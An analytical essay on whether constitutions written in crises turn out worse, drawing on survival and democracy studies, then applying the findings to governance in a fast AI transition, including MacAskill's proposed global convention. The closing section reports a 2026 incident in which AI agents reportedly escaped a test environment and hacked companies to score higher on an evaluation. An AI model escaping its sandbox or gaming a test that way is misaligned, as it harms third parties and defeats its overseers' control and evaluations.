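Even an honest referendum can be a weak restraint on framers. Voters must accept or reject the whole text, so framers can combine unpopular clauses with popular ones. Elkins and colleagues add that people may approve a poor constitution because they know how hard it was to produce and do not want to start again.

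One remedy is to give voters a better fallback. In 1978, Ecuador's military government let voters choose between a new constitution and the one from 1945, so they knew what they would get if they rejected the new one.

A higher approval threshold can also help. In the Seychelles in 1992, President Albert René's party dominated the commission that wrote the constitution. The opposition objected that the draft tied more than a third of the seats in parliament to the presidential vote. The draft needed 60 percent approval and failed in November, when more than 40 percent of voters rejected it. The commission then reconvened with the main opposition party taking part, allowed live television coverage and dropped the disputed formula. In June 1993 more than 70 percent of voters approved the new version.

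The first draft would have passed under a simple majority rule. Michel notes that constituent assemblies often require more than a simple majority, but referendums hardly ever do. But a higher threshold also lets a minority keep a bad constitution in place, and a country without a working government may not be able to spend another seven months on a second draft.

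## Whether constitutions born in crises turn out worse

Courts, approval thresholds and second drafts all take time, and the delay is justified only if constitutions written in a crisis would otherwise turn out badly. Elster thinks they tend to, but he is much more confident that the process is flawed than that the result is.

There is good evidence that crises destroy existing constitutions, and wars and coups have ended a great many. Hardly anyone has directly tested whether constitutions written in crises are worse than others. Statistics on failed constitutions don't answer this question, because a crisis can destroy one constitution without making its replacement any weaker.

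### What "worse" could mean

A new constitution might not last, the country might become less democratic or return to fighting under it, or the text might be unfair to some of the people it governs. Researchers have mostly studied lifespans and democracy scores because these are available for nearly every country. Renewed conflict is harder to attribute to the constitution, since people may go back to war for unrelated reasons, and fairness is even harder to score.

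A constitution can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Bulgaria's 1991 constitution has lasted, and the country became a democracy and joined the European Union under it. But the constitution also bans ethnic parties.

A constitution that lasts is not necessarily a good one. Elkins and colleagues generally favor stability, because institutions need time to become established and citizens need time to learn the rules. But they also point to Mexico, whose progressive 1917 constitution did not match the country's actual politics until the 1940s and did not produce real political competition until the 1990s. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next.

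### What ends constitutions

The survival study by Elkins and colleagues covers 792 constitutional systems, including interim and reinstated constitutions. By 2006, other constitutions had replaced 518, governments had suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

The researchers estimated the risk that a constitution ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. They report hazard ratios, which compare this risk with and without some condition while holding the other factors in the model constant. A ratio of 2 means twice the risk. Their main model, a Weibull model, assumes that the risk rises or falls steadily as a constitution ages. In their data the risk mostly falls, with bumps at around 10 and 35 years that such a model cannot reproduce. A more flexible model gave similar ratios.

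| Condition | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Coup | 2.21 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| Fall of ten points in the country's democracy score | 2.4 |
| Rise of ten points in the country's democracy score | 1.2 (not statistically significant) |
| A court can review laws | 0.57 |
| Easiest amendment procedure instead of the hardest | 0.05 |

The democracy figures use the Polity index, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic countries to +10 for the most democratic. The paper gives ratios for a one-point change, and the table compounds them over ten points.

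Constitutions that are easier to amend seem to last much longer. By the paper's estimate, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers count a change as an amendment if politicians follow the existing amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they do not. A flexible constitution can therefore count as surviving even after politicians have changed most of what it says. South Korea, for example, has thoroughly rewritten its constitution several times by amendment.

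Elkins and colleagues also expected constitutions to last longer if more people helped make them. They had no direct measure of participation in drafting, so they looked at ratification. In the most autocratic countries, constitutions that required a referendum or an elected convention had a 41 percent higher risk of ending than others. This disadvantage was smaller in more democratic countries and, at higher levels of democracy, became an advantage, perhaps because people don't feel bound by the result of a vote held under a dictatorship.

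None of these ratios shows whether constitutions born in crises die sooner, because the model includes crises during a constitution's life but has no variable for a crisis at its birth. The two main studies of democracy discussed below also lack one.

The survival model includes two measures of the circumstances in which a constitution was adopted. Occupation by a foreign power had no clear effect. A ten-point rise in the country's level of democracy around the year of adoption was associated with about a third less risk of the constitution ending. Countries seldom become that much more democratic without some upheaval, so this result does not support the idea that upheaval at adoption shortens a constitution's life. But it covers only upheavals that ended in greater democracy, which are not a representative sample of crises.

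### Nine years, 17 years or 19 years

Published figures for the lifespan of a typical constitution differ by nearly a factor of two because some are averages and others are medians. In the data Elkins and colleagues used in 2007, the average was 17 years and the median was nine, though some versions of the data put the median at eight. A few very old constitutions pull up the average.

However, the same researchers estimate that half of all constitutions are still in force at 18 years. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the figure at 19. The estimate differs from the observed median in how it treats constitutions that have not ended. In a simple list made in 2006, a constitution adopted in 2004 has a lifespan of two years, even if it goes on to last a century. A survival estimate treats it as having lasted *at least* two years. About a quarter of the constitutions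 in the data were still in force, so this difference could change the result a lot.

In a footnote to another paper, the source of the nine-year median, the same team says that allowing for constitutions still in force barely changes the results. That is hard to reconcile with an 18-year estimate. As a rough check, if every constitution faced the overall replacement rate of 4.6 percent a year, half would be gone after about 15 years, which is closer to 18 than to nine.

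For people about to adopt a constitution, 18 or 19 years is therefore the better first estimate of how long it will last, but they should adjust it heavily for their region. Constitutions last an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. About 7 percent of all constitutions last less than two years.

### Constitutions written under occupation

Foreign occupation is among the deepest crises a country can face. In *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul,…*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton identify 107 occupations and 42 constitutions that countries adopted during an occupation or within three years of its end. The 42 came from only 26 occupations, because some countries wrote several. About three-quarters of occupations therefore produced no new constitution, so the old one survives more often than the survival paper's count of 42 constitutions for 89 occupations might suggest.

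The occupation constitutions lasted an average of 13 years, with a median of four, while constitutions in general lasted an average of 17 years, with a median of nine. Most ended before the occupier left or soon afterwards. Of the few that outlived the occupation, half ended within two years.

Elkins and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Unlike a contract, which a court can enforce, a constitution has no outside enforcer. It lasts if the groups that do badly under it still prefer it to the risk of renegotiating it, and if enough people recognize a violation and resist it together. An occupier temporarily enforces the constitution for them, so local politicians have less reason to compromise and citizens get no practice in defending the rules. Cuba's 1902 constitution gave the United States a right to intervene, and rival Cuban factions responded by refusing to settle their differences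 and trying to draw the Americans in on their side.

Japan is the main exception. Its American-drafted constitution took effect in 1947 and has outlived nearly all the others. It was less foreign than its origins suggest. When the researchers compared its rights provisions with those of 70 older constitutions, the closest match was Japan's own constitution of 1889. Japanese negotiators also rejected a clause that would have given the state ultimate ownership of all land, and obtained a second chamber of parliament.

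After the Americans left, a political balance in Japan kept the constitution in place. The conservative Liberal Democrats wanted to revise it, especially Article 9, which renounces war, but they lacked the two-thirds majority in parliament needed to do so. The Socialists also had complaints but would not risk losing Article 9. In 1960 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi pushed a security treaty through parliament while the opposition was absent. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and he resigned. The researchers thought in 2007 that this balance had collapsed and that Japan would probably amend the constitution within a few years, but it had not done so a decade later.

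They contrast Japan with Iraq, where the 2005 constitution failed to settle the conflict and may have made it worse. The rights in Iraq's constitution drew little from the occupier, the US, whose constitution ranked 422nd out of 534 in similarity to Iraq's. Yet Iraq's constitution was still in force 20 years later, longer than most constitutions last. It counts as a success by lifespan, which is another reason not to judge constitutions by lifespan alone.

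Comparing occupation constitutions with all constitutions gives only crude support to the claim that crises produce worse ones. The benchmark includes many crisis constitutions, and several of the 42 occupation constitutions come from the same troubled countries, such as Afghanistan under the Soviets. In the survival model, which accounts for other factors, occupation at the time of drafting has a hazard ratio of 1.04, or almost no effect, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7. The published ratio does not support the occupation paper's claim that its general patterns hold up in the fuller models.

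### Does democracy improve?

In *When Talk Trumps Text*, Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) look at democracy instead of lifespan. They examined 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. According to their summary, democracy rose in 62 countries after a new constitution and fell or stayed level in 70. These counts total 132, so they presumably include some of the 118 countries more than once.

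The result also depends heavily on which index is used to measure democracy. The Polity index rose after 73 of the constitutions (62 percent of those with scores) and fell or stayed level after 45. The Unified Democracy Scores, which combine several indices, rose after 51 (41 percent of those with scores) and fell after 72. Neither percentage is strong evidence of the constitutions' effect, because many countries were becoming more democratic in this period anyway.

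To explain why some countries did better than others, the researchers divided constitution-making into drafting, debate and ratification, and judged how open each stage was to the public. Morocco's 2011 constitution, for example, counts as closed at the drafting stage because its drafters worked in private. Benin's of 1990 and Ecuador's of 2008 count as open.

Openness at the drafting stage mattered most. It was associated with a Polity score 2.2 to 3.2 points higher over the following decade, on a scale that spans 20 points. Openness in the debate made no clear difference, and neither did ratification, apart from a late effect on one of the two indices. These results contradict Elster, who favors an hourglass shape, with broad public involvement before and after the drafting and little during it. They also challenge Horowitz's claim that there was "not even a scintilla of evidence" that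 public participation makes constitutions more durable or democratic.

The finding is based on few cases. Only 17 constitutions had open drafting, and missing data reduced the main analyses to between 63 and 78 constitutions. Countries that are already becoming more democratic may also choose more open procedures. To deal with this, the researchers used general strikes before the process as an indirect measure of openness, assuming that strikes affect later democracy only by opening up the drafting. That assumption is hard to believe, since a general strike can weaken a dictator directly.

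### Open drafting or agreement among parties

Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, call the results of the team's 2017 book, *Constituents before Assembly*, highly debatable, though Negretto had endorsed the book as "a major contribution". They point out that drafting could count as open either because ordinary citizens had a say or because voters had freely elected the drafters. An elected assembly of party politicians may never consult the public. In Bulgaria in 1991, for example, citizens elected the assembly but had no direct part in its work.

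Negretto and his co-author therefore separated the two. They asked whether at least two independent political forces had to agree before a constitution could pass and, as separate questions, whether the public was consulted and whether there was a referendum. For 131 constitutions from 1900 to 2015, they compared the ten years before the process began with the ten years after adoption. They used a 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy that covers matters such as civil liberties and checks on the executive.

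| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several political forces had to agree | 0.234 | 0.504 | +0.270 |
| One force could decide alone | 0.213 | 0.319 | +0.106 |

Both groups improved, but the first improved by 0.164 more. This comparison of changes, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that stays the same within a country, such as its geography. When the researchers also adjusted for the democracy's age and the country's population and wealth, the extra improvement shrank to between 0.08 and 0.11. It faded after about six years. The estimated effects of consultation and referendums were close to zero, although the margins of error allow for a small benefit.

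Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021) argue in the published version of *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* that agreements help most at first because the parties to them are still about equally strong. Once one party becomes dominant, it can break the agreement. The *Online Appendix to "Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy"* gives a smaller effect of 0.065 when the analysis also includes party competition and the strength of civil society. Constitutions that needed three or more political forces to agree did no better than those that needed two.

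The two teams disagree less than it first appears, because a freely elected assembly with several strong parties would do well on both measures. They mainly conflict over cases such as Ecuador in 2008, which the first team counts as open and the second as controlled by a single party. The second team's evidence seems better here, because the team tests participation and elite agreement separately and compares each country with its own past. However, its sample leaves out constitutions that were adopted under a dictatorship and were in force mostly under one, so some of the worst failures are missing. The effect the second team finds is also modest.

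Later work on Chile gives some support to the emphasis on parties. In *Constraining Constitution-Making*, Chilton, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2024) found that most people they surveyed before the 2022 referendum supported limits on the framers in principle, but most also supported a proposal to nationalize mines that broke those limits. Interviews and other fieldwork suggested that political parties did more than public opinion to hold back framers who wanted to ignore the rules.

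Including more groups in the drafting can also make a constitution less likely to succeed. *Constitutional Drafting Processes and Constitutional Success* (Chilton, Mungan and Versteeg, 2025) models a process in which each group's representative seeks protections for that group. In the model, each representative asks for somewhat less as the number of groups grows, but the total still rises and the constitution's chance of success falls. Optimistic representatives ask for more, which lowers that chance further. This is only a model, but it fits the finding that a third party to the agreement adds no measurable benefit.

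### How unstable countries distort the comparison

Even if a study added a variable for whether a constitution was written in a crisis and found that such constitutions were shorter-lived, that would not show that the crisis was the cause. The result could be due to confounding. Unstable countries have more crises, so more of their constitutions are written in one. Their constitutions also tend to be short-lived for other reasons, such as poverty or a politically ambitious army.

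An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. It has 100 constitutions from stable countries, where they last 40 years on average, and 100 from unstable countries, where they last ten. A crisis at birth is assumed to make no difference.

| | Born in a crisis | Born in calm | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable countries | 20 | 80 | 40 years |
| Unstable countries | 80 | 20 | 10 years |
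| Average life in both groups together | 16 years | 34 years | |

Crises did not shorten the lives of the constitutions written during them, even though constitutions written in calm appear to last more than twice as long. Comparing constitutions only within each type of country would remove this apparent effect.

The benefits that researchers associate with long-lived constitutions present a similar problem. Elkins and colleagues report that countries attracted about four times as much foreign investment under constitutions that lasted more than 17 years as under shorter-lived ones. Rich, peaceful countries attract investors and also keep their constitutions, so the researchers sensibly decline to claim a causal link between longevity and investment.

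Confounding can also make crisis constitutions look better than they are. A country that writes its constitution just after a dictatorship falls starts with a very low democracy score that can hardly fall further, and some recovery might have happened under almost any constitution.

A fair test would need a definition of crisis that does not depend on whether a constitution followed. Researchers could then compare crisis and calm constitutions from the same country, or from countries with similar wealth and similar histories of coups and constitutional replacements. They would follow each constitution for the same number of years and record whether it survived, along with democracy, violence and the treatment of minorities. To see whether crises do harm in the ways Elster describes, they would also need to record how long the drafting took and whether armed groups threatened the framers.

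A constitution written during a war may fail because the war resumes, so researchers have reason to control for later crises. But a bad constitution may itself provoke a coup, and controlling for coups would then hide some of the harm the constitution did. It would be sensible to report results both with and without these controls.

Difference-in-differences would also have limits, because it assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths if their constitutions had come about in the same way. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer partly check this by assigning each constitution a false start date, before drafting began, and testing for an effect that should not exist. A study of crises would have more trouble passing this check, because a crisis is by definition a break with the country's earlier path.

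The right comparison also depends on the decision it is meant to inform. A scholar may want to know whether constitutions written in crises are worse than those written in calm times. Leaders in a crisis cannot wait for calm as if it were an option, so they need to know whether writing a constitution now is better than keeping the old one or adopting temporary rules. Many coups and regime changes pass without a new constitution, so researchers could compare those countries with countries that wrote one. In *Introduction*, a survey of newer research on what constitutions achieve, Chilton and Versteeg (2022) see progress on problems of this kind but no solution yet.

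### Using the opening

The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and David Landau disagree about what leaders should do in the meantime. In his lecture *The Future of Liberal Revolution*, Ackerman (1992) describes a revolution as a mobilized population's deliberate effort to change the basic principles of its political life, in which people come to divide time into a "Before" and a "Now". In the book that grew out of the lecture, he argues that liberal revolutionaries need to use this moment to make a constitution, and that they have much less time to do so than many people realize. He thought Poland, Hungary and Russia made a great mistake by settling for hasty amendments to their Communist constitutions.

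Later events only partly support him. In Hungary, the delay eventually let one party write a constitution alone. In Russia, a president who had just used tanks against parliament brought in a new constitution in 1993. But Poland's parties were still able to agree on a constitution in 1997, eight years after Communist rule ended.

Landau (2013) argues in *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong* that people should not idealize moments of constitution-making, which are "often traumatic events". He criticizes Elster and Ackerman for hoping that constitution-making can rise above ordinary politics. He thinks the realistic aim in many countries is to avoid dictatorship or a breakdown of order, mainly by stopping any one group from acting alone. Venezuela's 1999 assembly had no effective restraints and helped Hugo Chávez build a nearly authoritarian regime. In Bolivia, an attempt to impose a constitution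 on an unwilling minority almost caused a breakdown of order. Landau therefore doubts two popular recommendations, wide participation and a specially elected assembly, because either can strengthen a leader who already has a majority.

Constitution-making can be dangerous before drafting begins. Landau, in *The Importance of Constitution-Making*, describes how President Manuel Zelaya's attempt to call a constituent assembly in Honduras provoked a military coup in 2009. Landau complains that neither constitutional theory nor international law places any real restraints on such processes.

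Whether a restraint helps depends on who applies it. Landau suggested in 2013 that Egypt's army might be helping democracy by holding back the groups that had won the elections. The army's commander led the coup against President Morsi that July and became president the following year.

Joshua Braver raises a different difficulty in *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective*. He argues that citizens in Venezuela, Bolivia and Colombia saw their legislatures as corrupt tools of entrenched interests. Only an elected assembly had the standing to write a constitution, but the existing rules gave no legal way to call one. Landau replies in *The Trouble with Constituent Power in Latin America* that Bolivia had added such a procedure to its constitution several years earlier. Evo Morales's supporters bent and sometimes broke the resulting rules, but the rules still plausibly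 kept him from writing the constitution alone.

Ackerman fears that reformers will miss their chance, while Landau fears that a single faction will use it for itself. A country can avoid both if its framers act quickly but no group can pass the text without its rivals' support. Colombia did this in 1991, after gunmen had murdered three candidates in the run-up to the 1990 presidential election. No party dominated its assembly, which finished in about five months. But the government's war with the country's largest guerrilla group went on until 2016.

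## What this predicts for decisions in a fast AI transition

Colombia's framers worked during a civil war, but technology hardly changed in the five months they took. People who expect a fast AI transition doubt that future decision-makers will have this advantage. They think AI may speed up AI research and other technology so much that decades of change happen within a few years or less, which is called an intelligence explosion. A few people might then have to set lasting rules very quickly, as framers do in a crisis.

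### Who compares AI to a founding

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that technology could soon outpace the institutions meant to govern it. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Total research effort should therefore grow much faster once AI does about as much research as people do. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

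To show what that would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The colonial empires dissolve, and 30 new states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

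MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trouble because people and institutions would not speed up along with technology. They compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. They don't claim that fast progress would be worse overall. Their argument resembles Elster's worry about haste, but it would apply even if everyone stayed calm.

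Other writers call the arrival of AI a "constitutional moment", meaning a time when a society has to renegotiate its basic norms and institutions, whether or not anyone drafts a document. Their main concern is power. Governments currently need millions of people to carry out orders, fight and pay taxes, which gives those people some influence. If AI can do most of this work, the same laws might protect people much less, so even leaving the rules alone could bring radical change. These writers want society to avoid a catastrophe during this period and still be able to deliberate slowly afterwards.

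Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, is more concerned with who shapes the new order. In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Prof. Allen*, she argues that "technology always develops out of a moral vision", which makes AI a political question as well as a technical one. According to Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, she said that DOGE, the Trump administration's program of cuts to federal agencies, put into practice an extreme vision of the role that technology and a few of its wealthiest leaders should have in the world.

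William MacAskill has also compared his aims to the US Constitutional Convention. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he cited it as an example of locking in a process of deliberation that leaves room for experiments, rather than a particular outcome. The convention is an imperfect model, because the constitution it produced also protected slavery and made the states' equal votes in the Senate almost impossible to change.

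Nobody seems to have applied Elster's two paradoxes to decisions in a fast AI transition. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) cites him on secrecy and publicity, but it is about how the public could help write an AI model's "constitution", the principles its developer trains it to follow. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) applies Sieyès's idea of constituent power to simulated assemblies of AI characters. It concludes that these assemblies can only approximate that power because they have no democratic mandate. Predictions from Elster's work about an AI transition are therefore inferences, and their reliability depends on how closely decisions in such a transition resemble constitution-making.

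### A convention at the threshold

The most detailed proposal to test is MacAskill's plan for a global convention, released in January 2026 by Forethought, the research organization where he works. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the series as unfinished work that the organization does not plan to pursue, and says it is unclear whether enforcement would work.

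The plan begins with a threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts, guided by technical benchmarks, AI investment figures and economic indicators, would decide when the world had reached it. The United States would promise in advance that, at that point, it would pause frontier AI development for one month and host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system.

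The delegates would draft treaties on about ten subjects. Some concern AI directly, such as limits on further development, spending on safety, and who may access superintelligence. Others concern its consequences, including new weapons, claims to resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once governments no longer need human soldiers or police. The agenda would also leave room for unforeseen problems.

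MacAskill wants the threshold to come late enough that politicians can see what is about to happen, but before AI is dangerous enough to take over or one country is far more powerful than all the others. Several features of the plan have parallels in constitution-making, though he points out only some of them.

| Feature of the plan | Parallel in constitution-making | Where the link comes from |
|---|---|---|
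| A declared threshold prompts leaders to act | Crises create political will | MacAskill makes a similar argument without citing Elster |
| Delegates have one month | The median process takes ten months | Inference |
| The talks happen while rivals can still make threats | Outside force changes what each side can demand | MacAskill gives this as a reason for the timing |
| The United States has the most say | Conveners try to control assemblies | MacAskill compares the plan to the UN Charter |
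| Nobody has a defined power to approve the treaties | Framers write with the approver in mind | Inference |

### Getting leaders to keep the promise

AI progress is fairly gradual, so there may never be a day when governments obviously have to act. MacAskill argues that a declared threshold would turn it into a sudden step, making it easier for politicians to act and for civil society to organize. In Elster's terms, the panel would create some of the urgency of a crisis without waiting for a disaster.

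If it worked, this would improve on most historical crises, because delegates could meet before anything had collapsed. But the announcement might not alarm the people who have to respond. Ecuadorians voted against a constituent assembly in 2025 despite years of gang violence, and news that AI had passed a set of benchmarks would be much less vivid.

The United States would also have to promise the pause before the threshold, when the second paradox suggests that political will is scarce. A promise about the future is easier to make because it requires little now, but a later president may find it easy to break. MacAskill considers a related objection, that leaders will act without a plan if they see the intelligence explosion coming and refuse to pause if they don't. He replies that advocates can make leaders more likely to see it coming. That is plausible, but it doesn't give anyone the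 power to hold a reluctant president to the promise.

MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could supply some of this power by agreeing to stop work if the United States failed to keep its word. Their threat would be an extra-political resource, much like Solidarity's ability to call strikes in Poland. But it would probably weaken as the threshold approached. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. The more of the researchers' work AI can do, the less disruptive a strike would be.

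### Ten subjects in one month

One month is a tenth of the median time for writing a national constitution, and ten subjects would get about three days each. Norway's framers wrote theirs in five weeks in 1814, but it was one document for one country, and they could borrow from existing constitutions. A treaty on the rights of digital beings would have few models to draw on.

MacAskill expects much of the work to happen beforehand, as it often does when a new country writes a constitution. The history of the United Nations supports him. The San Francisco conference of 1945 took only two months, but American officials had been planning since 1939, and in earnest since early 1942, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*. One subcommittee met 45 times in nine months. By the end of 1943 the American draft had a small council with vetoes for the great powers,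 an assembly of all nations, a secretariat and a court. In late 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China agreed on the basics at Dumbarton Oaks, so the delegates in San Francisco had few of the main questions left to settle.

A one-month convention therefore looks feasible if its main participants have already agreed on most of the text. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* already includes a draft treaty in plain English, but that treaty would set up a joint project to build AI and would not cover the convention's whole agenda. It is also a draft by researchers rather than an agreement between governments.

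Delegates would have AI to help them, which no earlier framers had. A good system could compare drafts, find precedents, and check how clauses interact. Such a check might well have found the loophole in the Weimar constitution's emergency powers. But AI could not make governments trust one another or remove a conflict of interest. Faster drafting would not have given Iraq's Shia and Kurdish leaders a reason to keep negotiating with the Sunni members in 2005.

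MacAskill adds that the convention could continue if a month proved too short, although Nepal's repeated extensions are a reason for some caution. The consequences of failed talks would also matter a great deal. If American companies could resume development, the United States would have less to lose from failure than its rivals and could demand more in return for signing.

### Bargaining before one country pulls ahead

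MacAskill wants the convention to meet while other countries can still threaten to steal model weights, withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nash's bargaining model, in which a stronger fallback brings a larger share, shows why the timing matters. With invented numbers, a deal between the United States and all other countries might look like this:

| Time of the deal | US fallback | Others' fallback | US share | Others' share |
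|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the United States pulls far ahead | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Afterwards | 80 | 5 | 87.5 | 12.5 |

Other countries do much better from an early deal, but the United States does worse. People feel pressure to settle in a crisis because delay is harmful, whereas here delay might benefit the country whose agreement matters most. If waiting could leave the United States with nothing, it would prefer the early deal only if it put the chance of that above about 31 percent. At that risk, waiting has an expected value of about 60 (87.5 × 0.69), the same as the early deal.

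MacAskill's replies amount to reasons why the required risk could be lower. The gains from AI may be so large that a country would hardly notice the difference between getting 60 percent of them and getting 87.5 percent. An agreement would also make theft, supply cuts and preemptive attack less likely. Political leaders might be uneasy about an upheaval that could remove them from power, and they do not act only on their country's narrow interest. These are good reasons to think a deal is possible, but they depend heavily on whether leaders believe racing ahead is dangerous.

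An early deal also has to survive the change in power that follows it. MacAskill acknowledges the objection that the United States might soon be strong enough to ignore the treaties. He answers that it might choose to comply anyway, or that the treaties could require further AI development to take place in an international project. The second answer seems stronger because an international project would change who controls the technology instead of relying on goodwill. The democratic benefits that Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer associate with sharing power when a constitution is made faded after about six years, and AI could shift the balance of power between countries much sooner.

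### Who writes the text and who approves it

Other countries would contribute ideas at the convention, but MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the main decisions. He compares this to the UN Charter, which he says Americans wrote almost entirely. Van der Merwe and Hadshar attribute a larger role to Britain, citing evidence that its officials let the Americans take the credit to keep US public opinion on their side. They agree with him that other countries had little input.

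Conveners lost control in Philadelphia and Versailles partly because they could not stop the delegates from acting independently. A convener with the most advanced AI would be in a much stronger position, more like Nigeria's generals when they kept the right to make the final edits to a constitution. In San Francisco, the four great powers could block amendments from smaller countries, and the State Department chose which civil society groups attended. These groups won references to education and human rights and a formal role for nongovernmental organizations, but nothing on security or the Security Council veto.

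The list of treaties does not include a procedure for approving them. The procedure would affect what the delegates wrote, because a president who needs two-thirds of the Senate has to bargain with the opposition as well as with foreign governments. Woodrow Wilson failed to bargain with the opposition after the First World War, and the Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations. Roosevelt and Truman learned from his mistake and gave leading Republicans major roles in planning the UN.

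Approval also takes time. Fifty countries signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, and it came into force on 24 October, after the five permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. Four months was fast for an agreement of its size, but four times as long as MacAskill's proposed pause. Unless the pause lasted until ratification or countries applied the treaties provisionally, companies could resume development before the new rules took effect.

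### Where the comparison weakens

A treaty binds governments that already exist and can consent for themselves, so a convention would mostly avoid the paradox of founding. For the same reason, a majority of countries could not simply impose the result on the rest. The figures on how long constitutions take and how long they last are therefore only a rough guide.

The comparison is closer if one AI project ends up governing everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly builds superintelligence too. Its military and economic lead might then be so large that it became a world government in practice, and the rules about who controlled it would work like a constitution. Forethought thinks this possibility strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary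 agreement, because people could later design a better permanent agreement with AI's help. It also warns that a government might take over a private project in a crisis and end up with a project "set up in haste".

The temporary agreement would still need voting rules, and temporary rules can last, as the Continental Congress's rule of one vote per colony did. Forethought wants to avoid giving every country an equal vote, because around 100 small countries would then each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It prefers weighted votes with fixed weights. Fixed weights would stop a country from gaining power by creating large numbers of digital citizens, but they could become very unfair if populations changed a lot.

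Founding in stages also relies on conditions becoming calmer between the first agreement and the last. South Africa had a working interim government while its assembly wrote the final constitution. An AI transition might be more turbulent when a temporary agreement expires than when it began, and by then one party might be too strong to need a new agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements, such as those to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. This suggests settling the division of power early and leaving other questions, such as who owns distant resources in space, until people understand them better.

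The technology could also change during the talks. The delegates in San Francisco signed the Charter three weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, so most of them designed a collective security system without knowing about the weapon that would soon dominate it. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union blocked it. A pause would reduce this problem for an AI convention but not remove it, because people could keep finding new uses for existing systems.

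Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) face this difficulty with the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit the computation used to train AI, track AI chips to verify compliance, and ban certain research. They believe that it would work if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also say the political will does not yet exist. If that will grows only as AI becomes more capable, governments may be ready to adopt such a treaty only when it is no longer enough.

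Finally, some mistakes made in a fast AI transition might be permanent, whereas constitutional mistakes are usually reversible. Half of all constitutions last no more than about 19 years, and Norway repealed its ban on Jews after 37 years. But a regime with an automated army might never have to give up power, and a country that had claimed most of the resources in space might never have to share them. Haste is therefore more dangerous than it was for most framers, but failing to decide in time could also do permanent harm.

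### What an incident and a letter achieved in 2026

Events in 2026 provide a small test of whether alarm creates political will. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its own training, and Altman later said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

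A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Its central request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The employees wanted governments to be able to slow development later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

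The letter's timing fits Elster's second paradox, but the incident may not have caused the letter. A statement with so many signatures probably takes more than a week to organize, and some signatories had held similar views for years. Most of their colleagues did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) gives an early count of 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, about 4 percent of their combined staff. Anthropic had the highest share, at nearly 10 percent.

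In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Constitution-making has the same problem, because people with a stake in the rules are often best placed to propose them. Also in September, President Trump brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

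Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 may show how much a company is willing to give up when its competitors have made no such promise.

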